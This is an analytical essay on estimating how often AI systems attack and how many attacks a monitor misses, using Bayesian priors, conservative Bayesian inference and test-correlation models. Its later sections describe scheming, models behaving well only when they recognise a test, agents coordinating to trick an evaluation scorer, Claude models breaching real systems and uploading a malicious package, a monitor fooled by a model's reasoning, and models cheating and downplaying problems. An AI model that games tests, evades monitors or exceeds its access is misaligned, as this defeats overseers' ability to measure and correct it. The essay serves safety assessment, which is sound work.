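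### Why a clean test leaves the prior in charge

A Bayesian 95% upper limit can be almost identical to a frequentist one. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian limit after n clean tasks is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the Clopper-Pearson formula with one extra clean task. For the running example, the Bayesian limit is 997.7 attacks per million and the frequentist limit is 998.1. A reader might wrongly conclude from this agreement that the prior hardly matters.

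The prior does matter, because the agreement concerns rates around one in 1,000, where the test has some power. D'Agostini shows this by plotting the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data at each possible rate. For a clean test, the likelihood is (1 − p)^n, which falls steeply once p is well above 1/n and is almost flat when p is well below it. Where the likelihood is flat, the data cannot change the prior's relative weights for different rates.

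Differences within that flat region matter when a deployment has a million tasks. A system that attacks 100 times per million tasks has a 74% chance of a clean test, and one that attacks once per million has a 99.7% chance. A clean result on the 3,000 test tasks therefore lowers the odds of the worse system relative to the better one by only about a quarter. If the analyst thought the two equally likely before the test, they are still almost equally likely afterwards, although the worse system would make a hundred times as many attacks in deployment.

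The next table applies several priors to the same clean test, with the miss rate at 5.2% throughout.

| Prior for attack propensity | Expected attacks per million | Expected missed attacks per million | Chance of no attack in the next million tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 333 | 17 | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys | 167 | 8.7 | 5.5% |
| Even across orders of magnitude, from one in a billion to 1 | 27 | 1.4 | 52% |
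| Beta(0.01, 9.99) | 3.3 | 0.17 | 94% |
| Half "never", half one in 10,000 | 43 | 2.2 | 57% |
| Half "never", half Jeffreys | 1.7 | 0.09 | 99.0% |
| Half "never", half uniform | 0.11 | 0.006 | 99.97% |

The expected number of missed attacks varies by a factor of about 3,000. By contrast, changing the prior for the miss rate from Jeffreys to uniform raises the posterior mean only from 5.2% to 5.4%, because the testers observed ten misses.

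The prior in the third row follows a suggestion by D'Agostini. If experts believe a process is rare but cannot say how rare, they can treat each order of magnitude as equally plausible. They then have to choose the lowest rate the prior allows. Lowering that limit from one in a billion to one in a trillion reduces the estimate from 1.4 missed attacks to 0.9, and the test results don't show which limit is right.

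The prior in the fourth row is less cautious than it looks. Its mean is one attack in 1,000 tasks, and it carries the weight of only ten imaginary trials, but it puts about 90% probability on rates below one in a million. Its mean is still one in 1,000 because it puts a small probability on much higher rates. The clean test largely rules out those higher rates, so the estimate drops to 3.3 attacks per million tasks. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) warns against choosing a prior for a rare event by setting its mean, and reports that credible intervals can perform very badly even when that mean equals the true rate.

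In many AI evaluations the prior does wash out. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predict how often a system will succeed on a benchmark from at most 31 results. For a beta prior with mean μ and the weight of κ imaginary trials, the posterior mean after x events in n trials is

κ/(κ + n) × μ + n/(κ + n) × x/n

They use κ = 2, so after 31 results the prior has only 6.1% of the weight. Changing μ from 0.1 to 0.9 moves their prediction by less than five percentage points.

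After 3,000 tasks, the prior's weight would be under 0.1%. But when x is zero, the second term disappears and the estimate is κμ/(κ + n). Changing μ from 0.1 to 0.9 then still raises the estimate ninefold, from 67 to 600 attacks per million tasks. That difference would be too small to matter for a benchmark score, but over a million tasks it amounts to 533 attacks.

*Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (2016) shows more generally that, for a broad class of priors, some true rates are so low relative to the number of observations that the posterior mean is certain to be wrong by more than the rate itself. With a uniform prior, for example, the estimate after 3,000 tasks can never be below 333 attacks per million, even for a system whose true rate is one in ten million.

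D'Agostini recommends checking a default prior by computing the posterior median as well as the 95% limit, and asking whether the median is believable. In the running example, the median is 231 attacks per million tasks with the uniform prior and 76 with the Jeffreys prior. An analyst who would not bet at even odds that there are more than 76 attempted attacks per million tasks doesn't hold the Jeffreys prior and shouldn't report the resulting mean as a belief.

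### One disposition, many copies

All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so if one copy is disposed to attack, all are. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is disposed to attack and produces one missed attack per 1,000 tasks, and a 99% chance that it never attacks. Over a million tasks, the expected number of missed attacks is 1% × 1,000 = 10, but the chance of at least one is only 1%.

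If an analyst uses the average rate, one in 100,000, and treats the tasks as independent, the expected count is still 10, but the calculated chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995%. The mistake is drawing the disposition separately for every task, as though each copy had its own 1% chance of being dangerous. A simulation should draw the propensity once per simulated deployment and use it for all million tasks. With the Jeffreys priors, this gives a 76% chance of at least one missed attack, while using the average rate of 8.7 per million would give 99.98%.

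The two analysts would also react differently to a first incident. If an audit later finds one missed attack, the analyst who assumed a shared disposition knows that the model is dangerous and expects another 1,000 missed attacks in the next million tasks, while the analyst who assumed independence still expects ten.

If the work is divided between two models, each with an independent 1% chance of the same disposition, the expected number of missed attacks is still ten. The chance of any missed attack rises to about 2%, but if one of the models is dangerous, the number of missed attacks falls from 1,000 to about 500. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developer would be less able to survive 1,000 missed attacks than 500.

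Communication between copies can add to the dependence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reports that, although the agents ran in separate sandboxes, they found a universal way to cheat on their evaluation within four hours and then coordinated efforts over several days to trick its scorer.

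### Where a prior can come from

A developer can base the prior for a new model on the records of earlier ones, but for ordinary benchmark scores, even extensive records may add little. Ergun and colleagues built priors from more than 11,000 records of public evaluations. On the public test set, these priors had an average error score of 0.2003, slightly worse than the 0.1996 from a constant starting guess of 50%.

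Priors on attacks can also be wrong because models change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recreated a scenario in which one of its models had attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so in about 30%. A prior based on Mythos 5 would have been too pessimistic about the newer models, and if Mythos 5.1 had come first, a prior based on it would have been too optimistic about Mythos 5.

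**Pooled evaluations.** A hierarchical model estimates how much rates vary between tasks or systems and uses that to help estimate each rate. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) describes a version in which each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution whose two parameters have their own priors. Estimates for tasks with little data then draw partly on data from tasks with more.

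One of their examples shows that those upper-level priors can determine which system the estimate favours. Two invented systems answer questions on three tasks. They tie on the two large tasks, and on the small one system B gets 115 of 200 right against A's 100. An interval computed by resampling the data does not show which system is better. The hierarchical model correctly favours B, but its prior had the weight of about 4,000 imaginary questions and already put B's success rate at 52.5% and A's at 50%. With the two priors swapped and the data unchanged, the estimate favours A by about one percentage point.

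Pooling helps most when attacks are common enough to have been observed in some systems, because the analyst can then see how much attack rates vary. If every earlier system had a clean record, the pooled data have the same flat likelihood as the single test, and the prior for the upper-level parameters determines the result. Longjohn and colleagues' default gives both parameters the same exponential prior, which is equivalent to a uniform prior on the average rate. That may suit accuracy scores, but for attack rates it implies a 95% prior probability that the average system attacks on more than one task in 20.

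**Expert judgement.** Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, in which experts give probabilities separately, following a fixed procedure, and the analyst checks how well calibrated they are. An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many past questions with known answers. There are hardly any for attacks that occur in one in a million tasks, so an analyst has to assume that experts who are well calibrated on more common events are also well calibrated on very rare ones. Longjohn and colleagues also mention the difficulty of eliciting people's prior knowledge and expressing it as a distribution.

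**Arguments about training.** People also infer a system's likely goals from how its developer trained it. The most discussed case is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects estimates of scheming to depend heavily on priors. For future systems that outperform top human experts at almost all intellectual work, he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming only to around 3%, even if the systems' design, their observed behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all looked favourable. He thought there was about a 15% chance that all three would. To get from 3% to the 0.25% limit he had in mind for existential risk, a developer would need other evidence that reduced the estimate by a further factor of about 13.

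Greenblatt's estimate for the systems of April 2026 was much lower. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he put the chance that the best internal systems were scheming in a moderately coherent way at about 0.5%. He argued that these systems could not do much misaligned reasoning without somebody noticing, and that their unreliability made training less likely to reinforce a long-term scheme. He expected the probability to be several times higher by the end of the year. Separately, he gave a probability of about 8% to incidents in which some copies of a current system seriously pursue a strongly misaligned objective that nobody gave them.

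Greenblatt offers these as best guesses, mostly without a full argument. He says he could probably lower the 0.5% if he knew more about how the developers had trained and tested the systems. When the central guess is low, uncertainty can raise an average more than it can lower it.

The expected number of missed attacks in deployment is proportional to Greenblatt's probability of scheming. If a scheming system would produce one missed attack per 1,000 tasks, a 0.5% probability of scheming means five expected missed attacks in a million tasks, and 3% means 30. Someone who thinks scheming is ten times less likely than Greenblatt does gets a tenth of his estimate. A test that finds no attacks could settle the disagreement only if a scheming system might attack during the test.

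Sometimes an analyst can replace part of the prior with data. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem that 2,000 runs of a model typically show no failure, which leaves the failure rate unknown. The method applies to models that have been further trained to make a certain failure rarer. It reverses the effect of that training on the model's output probabilities until the failure is common enough to count, then calculates the rate in the unmodified model. The analyst must specify the failure and the prompt. The method does not estimate how often such prompts will occur in deployment or reveal kinds of attack that nobody thought to specify.

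The analyst should start with measured rates and a pooled model if earlier systems have shown the behaviour. If nobody has observed it, every method on the list requires the analyst to judge how similar the new system is to something else. An analyst who trusts none of these judgements can use a worst-case prior and accept a higher estimate.

### When the system behaves differently under test

The update so far assumes that a system disposed to attack would do so as often in testing as in deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens without that assumption. In its example, a company thinks its coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and will then use the assistant 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant writes vulnerable code on 1% of tasks, whether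 or not it is being tested, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1,000. A clean result then lowers the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

If a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, it can behave perfectly in all 1,000 tests and write vulnerable code afterwards. It is then as certain to pass as an aligned assistant, so the company's probability that the assistant is misaligned stays at 50%.

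Making the tests indistinguishable from real use does not restore the first result, because a strategic assistant would then misbehave rarely enough to have a good chance of passing. If it gains nothing from compliance, its best rate of misbehaviour is about one in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests and an average of ten vulnerabilities in use. By Bayes' rule, a clean test lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%.

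In the running example, the same reasoning gives a strategic system an attack rate of about one in 3,000. An analyst who starts with even odds that the system never attacks, and then sees a clean test, expects 90 attacks in a million tasks and expects the monitor to miss 4.7 of them. That is about 50 times the 0.09 missed attacks in the other calculation that started with half the weight on "never attacks". The tests are equally realistic in both calculations, but here the system picks the attack rate that the tests are least able to rule out.

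A real system may recognise only some tests. If it recognises a random nine in ten and behaves well on those, the 3,000 clean tasks carry about as much information as 300, and the Jeffreys estimate rises from 8.7 to about 87 missed attacks. A grader who overlooks nine attacks in ten would weaken the evidence by the same amount. The developer can compensate for either problem by running more tests.

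More tests are of no use if the system may recognise the whole test. Let q be the chance that a system disposed to attack, at rate a, sees through the test from the start and behaves throughout. Its chance of passing is

q + (1 − q)(1 − a)^n

This probability never falls below q, however large n becomes, so a clean test can favour "never attacks" by at most 1/q to 1. If q is 10%, no number of clean tasks can reduce the odds of a dangerous disposition by more than a factor of ten.

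Even a tiny q can dominate the estimate. The analyst who put half the weight on "never" and half on the Jeffreys prior estimated 0.09 missed attacks, but if q is one in 1,000, the estimate becomes about 26. In the rare cases where the system saw through the test, the analyst has learned nothing about its propensity, and under the Jeffreys prior it attacks on half of its tasks on average. Taken literally, this is unrealistic, because a monitor that catches 95% of attacks would sound the alarm within the first few tasks and the operator would stop the deployment. A lower, more believable attack rate for these cases would reduce the 26, but the analyst would have to supply that rate because the test provides no evidence about it.

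Kovařík and colleagues also describe a system that sometimes sees unmistakable evidence of whether it is being tested or deployed. If it expects such evidence to be common in deployment, it can behave well whenever it is unsure and attack only when it sees a clear sign of deployment. Testing then provides no information about deployment, however many tests are run. If such evidence is common in tests but rare in deployment, an input without it is probably real, so the system attacks on such inputs and the tests that lack clues can catch it. A test suite should therefore contain the signs that the system will see in real use.

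Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* predicts that the most capable models will increasingly realise when they are being evaluated, which would make such evaluations less useful. This matters a great deal for the earlier example, which assigned a 1% probability to the system being disposed to attack. A system that produces one missed attack per 1,000 tasks must attack at least that often, so it would have at most a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests if it behaved as it does in deployment. Passing them all would then cut the 1% to 0.05% or less. Anyone who still assigns 1% after the test must think that a system disposed to attack would have behaved differently during it.

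### Whether "never attacks" survives the incidents of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The incidents happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

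For those models, "never attacks" is false if it refers to all tasks. Strictly, it is false of every language model, because these models give some probability to every possible answer. If a hypothesis gives an event zero probability, a single occurrence permanently reduces the hypothesis's own probability to zero. An analyst can avoid this problem by replacing "never" with a rate such as one in a billion, which barely changes the estimate and lets the hypothesis's probability fall gradually.

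It is harder to say whether the hypothesis still deserves half the weight for a new model on ordinary work. Anthropic considers this misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The models in the exercises also ran without the safeguards on its released products. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. But its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

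The incidents also show that a system can attack without scheming, so the prior has to cover attacks with and without it. This weakens a common argument for a high weight on "never", which is that current systems almost certainly never attack because they are very unlikely to be scheming, perhaps 0.5%. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away signs that its targets are real. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes milder faults of a similar kind, such as cheating and downplaying problems, mostly on difficult tasks.

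Lowering the weight on "never" raises the estimate sharply. With the Jeffreys prior as the alternative and the same 3,000 clean tasks, the estimate is 0.09 missed attacks for a weight of 50%, 0.74 for 10%, and 4.4 for 1%. The test results give no reason to prefer one of these weights over another.

Misbehavior rates vary widely with the mix of tasks, so the incidents don't provide a simple rate to use instead. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is 0.015 per million. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it found incidents comprising six runs, or 43 per million. In the recreated scenario, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 80% of runs.

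A more useful question is how often a situation like the one in the exercises will arise in deployment. Suppose it arises in one task in 100,000, and the system attacks in 80% of those cases and in no others. The system would then attack eight times in a million tasks on average, but would have a 98% chance of never attacking in the developer's 3,000 tests. Researchers can investigate how often the situation arises by studying real tasks, and how often the system attacks when it does by staging the situation many times.

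The monitor's miss rate needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic ran a new set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after it has acted, on the transcripts of the incidents. They caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, where the same reasoning that led the model to attack also persuaded the monitor that the model's surroundings were simulated. For attacks of that kind, the 5.2% miss rate from staged attacks is the wrong number to multiply by, and the monitor could miss all eight attempts.

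## Limiting how much the prior can decide

The seven priors applied to the clean test gave very different estimates, partly because each required assumptions about details on which hardly anyone has a view, such as how often the system attacks if it ever does. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the analyst leave such details unspecified. The analyst states a few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable posterior.

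### Deriving the simplest case

The method comes from work on safety-critical software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). They point out that experts struggle to state even one or two points of their prior, let alone the whole distribution. In a typical example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), an expert is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001, which is consistent with infinitely many priors.

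Suppose an assessor is θ sure that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to know how confident to be that it is at most b, a less demanding limit. The system then passes n independent trials. By Bayes' rule, the confidence is G/(G + B), where G is the prior weight on rates up to b, with each rate weighted by its chance of a clean test, and B is the same sum for rates above b. The least favourable prior makes G as small and B as large as the stated belief allows:

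1. The weight θ has to go somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean test is least likely at ε itself, so putting all of θ there makes G smallest.
2. The remaining 1 − θ can go anywhere above ε. Any of it at or below b would count in favour of the claim, so all of it goes above b.
3. Among rates above b, a clean test is most likely just above b, so putting the weight there makes B largest.

The guaranteed confidence is therefore

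θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. With a good rate ε of one in 100,000 and a bad rate b of one in 1,000, an assessor who starts 90% sure needs 755 clean trials to reach 95% confidence. One who starts at 50% needs 2,973, almost the same as the 2,995 for the frequentist bound. These two numbers are close because moving from 50% to 95% takes a test result 19 times as likely under the good rate as under the bad one, and the frequentist bound takes a result that would occur one time in 20 under the bad rate.

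### The 3,000 clean tasks

The table shows the method's results for the running example at four levels of prior confidence that the system attacks on at most one task in 100,000. The last column is the highest possible posterior mean for attack propensity multiplied by the 5.2% miss rate.

| Prior confidence θ | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 | Confidence in that limit after 3,000 clean tasks | 95% limit after 3,000 clean tasks, attacks per million | Highest expected missed attacks per million |
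| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5,191 | 68.4% | 1,722 | 19.7 |
| 50% | 2,973 | 95.1% | 991 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 755 | 99.4% | 259 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 0 | 99.95% | 10 | 0.6 |

An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs more tests than a frequentist, and one who starts with 99% needs none. The method also cannot get more information from a test than the test contains. For a limit of 20 attacks per million tasks, the 3,000 clean tasks raise a prior confidence of 90% only to 90.3%.

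The expected number in the last column comes from a different worst prior. With θ at 90%, this prior puts the other 10% on a rate of about one attack in 2,800 tasks. A system with a higher rate would do more harm but would probably have failed the test, and one with a lower rate would probably have passed but would do less harm. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) make the general point that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, set of beliefs, model and set of observations. An analyst therefore has to repeat the optimisation for each number in a report.

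A single stated belief guarantees very little before any testing. Bishop and colleagues ask whether an expert who is 99% sure that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 can safely treat it as one in 1,000. The expert can't, because the belief allows the other 1% of probability to go to a system that always fails, which alone makes the expected rate one in 100, or 10,000 failures per million tasks. They call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until the expert also has extensive evidence of failure-free working. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the worst-case expected rate falls to about 11 per million, because a system that fails often would almost certainly have failed at least one of them.

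The method also bounds the results when the prior puts half its weight on "never attacks" and leaves the other half unspecified. The expected number of missed attacks is then at most 4.8 per million tasks, about 55 times the 0.09 found when the other half follows the Jeffreys prior. The chance of no attack in the next million tasks is at least 50.6%, compared with 99.0% with the Jeffreys prior. The worst case for this second bound is a system that attacks about 6.5 times per million tasks. Such a system is almost certain to attack in deployment but has a 98% chance of passing the test, so a clean test raises the guaranteed chance of no attack only from 50% to 50.6%.

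The same beliefs give a higher guarantee over fewer tasks. The chance of no attack in the next 3,000 tasks is at least 82.8%, and if those tasks are also free of attacks, the same figure applies to the next 6,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in this way. Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series has made over 62 million, so the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and those months then supply evidence for a larger fleet. An AI developer could expand a deployment in the same way, provided somebody would notice an attack, because a missed attack would make a stage look clean and seem to justify a larger deployment.

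Tests from before a change can also count in part if the assessor states how likely it is that the change made things no worse. In a worked example for self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with 80% confidence in a target rate and 90% confidence that the change made things no worse. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old one raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. More driving in the old setting cannot raise it further, because the stated beliefs set the limit. A developer who has retrained a model could use this argument instead of discarding all earlier tests, but would have to defend the belief that retraining did no harm.

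### Tests that are not independent

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that test results are independent. Its model adds a second unknown, the chance that a failure follows a failure. If that chance exceeds the overall failure rate, failures and successes both come in runs. In the extreme case the first result repeats forever, so a system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of a clean test of any length. The assessor states a probability that the results are positively correlated, and the worst prior assigns all of that probability to a bad system whose results repeat in this way.

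If the assessor has any doubt that test results are independent, further clean tests can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence. Suppose the assessor who is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 also gives a 1% probability to positive correlation between test results. The guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most one in 1,000 is 98.4% after 3,000 clean tasks, 82% after 300,000 and 0.4% after a million. In the worst prior, the good system fails on exactly one task in 100,000, so it has only a one-in-22,000 chance of completing a million tasks without a failure. A bad system with correlated results is then a far better explanation for a million clean tasks.

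The decline disappears if the 90% is the prior probability that the system never fails, because such a system can pass any number of tests. Confidence then rises towards θ/[θ + (1 − b)φ], where φ is the probability of positive correlation. If φ is 5%, the limit is 94.7%, so confidence cannot reach 95% however many tests the system passes without failure.

A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the limit on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, with 100,000 clean tests, the 99% limit is 0.000047 if the assessor is certain of independence. A 0.35% probability of positive correlation raises it to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. They explain that a run of successes can be misleading if, for example, the tests were unusually easy or there was an error in how they were generated. An AI system that recognises the whole test and behaves well throughout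 would produce the same pattern.

### Overlooked and misrecorded failures

Another explanation they give is that the test oracle, the person or program that decides whether each test passed, is faulty. The simplest case assumes a perfect oracle. If the oracle's errors are independent, more tests can make up for them, as in the ordinary Bayesian update. The assessor who needed 755 clean tasks with a perfect oracle needs about 7,550 if the oracle catches a tenth of attacks.

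That figure assumes that the assessor knows what share of attacks the grader catches. If the grader might miss every attack of the kind this system makes, the effect is the same as if the tests were perfectly correlated. The assessor therefore needs separate evidence, such as staged attacks, to put an upper limit on the probability that the grader misses them all.

The closest published work concerns failures that were noticed but recorded in too little detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They compare assessors who know which kind of error occurred with assessors who see only the total number of errors. Their model does not include wrong labels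 or uncertain counts.

Knowing the kind of error, and not just the total, makes no difference until the first error occurs, but then it matters a great deal. Suppose all the assessors begin 90% sure that the monitor meets a very strict target, and reach 95% confidence in a looser limit after a long clean run. The monitor then makes one error. An assessor who sees only the total can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further successes. An assessor who knows the kind of error, but has set a minimum only for the total error rate, can never regain it. If this assessor also sets a tiny minimum for each kind of error, recovery is possible, but it can take about a thousand times as many successes as for the assessors who see only totals.

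The assessor with less information therefore gets the more reassuring answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) claims that the approach allows the use of prior knowledge "without inducing dangerously optimistic biases", but this result shows that the claim needs qualifying. The guarantee covers every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but only for the chosen model and the evidence entered into it. Salako and Muhammad handle missing labels by repeating the calculation for every possible split between the two kinds of error and reporting the lowest confidence. An AI developer whose log doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms could do the same.

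### Why one failure can be decisive

The permanent loss of confidence also occurs in the simplest case. Being "90% sure that the rate is at most one in 100,000" is compatible with a prior that puts the whole 90% on a rate of exactly zero. That prior is favourable after a clean test but the least favourable after one attack, because a system with a rate of zero cannot attack. The attack removes the entire 90%, leaving all the weight on rates above b, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. Later successes cannot restore it, since they only redistribute weight among the remaining rates.

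The assessor who considers two kinds of error has the same problem. Setting a minimum only for the total error rate still allows the belief that a good monitor raises false alarms but never misses a danger, and a single miss refutes that belief.

Stating a minimum rate avoids this. Suppose the assessor is certain that the attack rate is at least one in a billion. After one attack, the assessor needs about 14,600 clean tasks to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in 1,000, compared with 755 if there had been no attack. Lowering the minimum to one in a trillion raises the requirement after one attack to about 21,500. The minimum doesn't affect the answer until the first attack, so an assessor may give it little thought before then.

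A more detailed prior can also help. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper lets the assessor assign probabilities to several ranges of the failure rate, then finds the lowest chance consistent with them that the next m uses will all succeed. With only two ranges, that chance is always zero after at least one failure and one success. The worst prior puts the lower range's weight on a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and the upper range's weight arbitrarily close to certain failure. Thousands of successes would be extremely unlikely if failure were nearly certain, but that prior leaves no other possibility. With three or more ranges, an intermediate range can remain possible after the failure, although the resulting chance may still be too low to be useful.

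As the ranges become narrower and more numerous, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation. With few ranges, the added caution can require many more trials. For 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will succeed, a uniform prior requires 4,602 trials without a failure. Three ranges with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, and the same probabilities as the uniform prior, require 46,861. With one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

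Salako and Muhammad think it is misguided to call zero confidence "too" conservative, because it exposes a claim that the assessor's beliefs and evidence cannot rule out. That is a good reason to investigate the beliefs, but not to reject a system. If adding a minimum of one in a billion raises confidence from zero to 95%, the zero was mostly a result of beliefs the assessor had not stated.

### Named priors and robust Bayesian analysis

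Repeating the calculation under several named priors, as in the table of seven, is a simpler way to show the prior's influence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses three beta priors that all have a mean of one failure in 10,000 but put 60%, 63% and 83% of their weight below that rate. Applied to the 3,000 clean tasks, they would give 87, 77 and 25 expected attacks per million.

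Readers can find their own view in such a list, and each answer follows from a complete set of beliefs that somebody might hold. But the range of answers depends on who drew up the list. These three answers differ by a factor of 3.5, while the earlier seven differed by a factor of about 3,000. Either list could leave out a reasonable prior that gives a worse result.

Robust Bayesian analysis instead finds the highest and lowest answers over a whole class of priors. For an assessor who puts half the weight on "never" and leaves the rest open, the expected number of missed attacks per million ranges from essentially zero to 4.8. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain that a robust analyst uses the gap between the highest and lowest answers to judge whether ignorance about the prior matters, while a conservative analyst asks only whether the worst answer is acceptable.

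One common class of priors starts from a named prior and lets a small share of its weight move anywhere. If a tenth of the weight of the "half never, half Jeffreys" prior can move, the expected number of missed attacks can rise from 0.09 to as much as 1.4. An estimate that can grow about sixteenfold from such a change is too sensitive to the prior to support a release decision by itself.

A conservative estimate can be lower than one from a named prior. With θ at 90%, the worst case is 1.2 missed attacks, while the Jeffreys prior gives 8.7. The Jeffreys prior puts only 0.2% of its weight on rates of at most one in 100,000, so its user starts out much more pessimistic. Among all priors that share that 0.2%, the worst case is about 68 missed attacks. Anyone comparing the two methods should check that they start from comparable beliefs.

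### Is θ any easier to defend than a full prior?

Conservative Bayesian inference removes the judgements implicit in the shape of the prior, but θ is still a judgement. Raising it from 50% to 90% cuts the required number of clean tasks from 2,973 to 755. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad recommend setting θ through formal expert elicitation, based on evidence such as independent tests, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems. They add that this evidence may leave several values defensible, in which case the assessor should vary θ.

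Reviewers can more easily dispute a prior stated as "90% sure of at most one attack in 100,000 tasks" than one stated as the two parameters of a beta distribution, but the clearer wording doesn't justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues claim a substantial benefit only where a design supports strong expectations of safety before road testing. That support is weak for AI attack propensity. Anthropic audited its models before release and found no warning of the severe misbehaviour they later showed. Until developers have better evidence, a table of results with the prior confidence θ ranging from 10% to 90% is more informative than a single result at 90%, because it shows whether the decision to deploy depends on θ.

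The other common objection is that the worst prior may not describe anyone's beliefs. It puts all its weight on one or two exact rates, and it changes with the length of the test and the question asked. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints. Nobody has to believe the worst prior, which only has to be consistent with those constraints.

This reply is convincing when the result serves as a guarantee, such as "anyone who accepts these beliefs should be at least 95% confident", but not when somebody treats it as a forecast. The 1.2 missed attacks in the table are the most that an assessor with θ at 90% could expect, given the model and the 5.2% miss rate, and most priors with the same θ would give fewer. An operator deciding how many people to hire to investigate missed attacks would do better with an ordinary posterior mean, reported with its prior.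 If a reader finds the worst prior absurd, the assessor can state the belief that excludes it and, if evidence supports that belief, repeat the calculation.

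## Checking whether the stated uncertainty is right

The estimates for the running example range from 0.006 to 83,000 missed attacks per million tasks. Each follows from its assumptions, so checking the arithmetic won't show which one to believe. But an analyst can check whether a method states its uncertainty correctly in cases where somebody knows the answer.

### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of repeated tests in which a procedure's interval contains the true value. To measure it, an analyst picks a true rate, simulates the test many times and counts how often the interval contains that rate. Coverage can depend on the rate picked. After 3,000 tasks with no attacks, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on attack propensity is 998 attacks per million tasks, and the procedure has at least 95% coverage at every true rate. The 95% upper limit from the Jeffreys prior is lower,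 at 640 per million. Its coverage is 100% at any true rate below 640 per million but only 86% at 650 per million, because a system with that rate has a 14% chance of completing the test without an attack, and the Jeffreys limit is then too low.

A Bayesian can fairly reply that the 95% is an average over rates drawn from the prior, not a guarantee for any one fixed rate. If the analyst draws a new true rate from the Jeffreys prior before each simulated test, that rate falls within the limit 95% of the time. This confirms the calculation, but it can't show that the rates of real systems resemble draws from the prior.

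If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 5% of the events they give a 5% chance will happen. A procedure can have correct coverage and still mislead someone who reads its confidence level as a probability. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate systems, the certification rule worked as designed, but only 69% of the "95% confidence" certificates were true. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a forecaster who gives every system the same average failure probability can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing safe systems from dangerous ones.

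Nobody can directly check coverage or calibration for catastrophes, because coverage requires a known true rate and calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Suppose a developer gives each of ten releases a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If that is right, there is about a 99% chance that none of them will. If the true chance is 1% per release, there is still about a 90% chance that none will.

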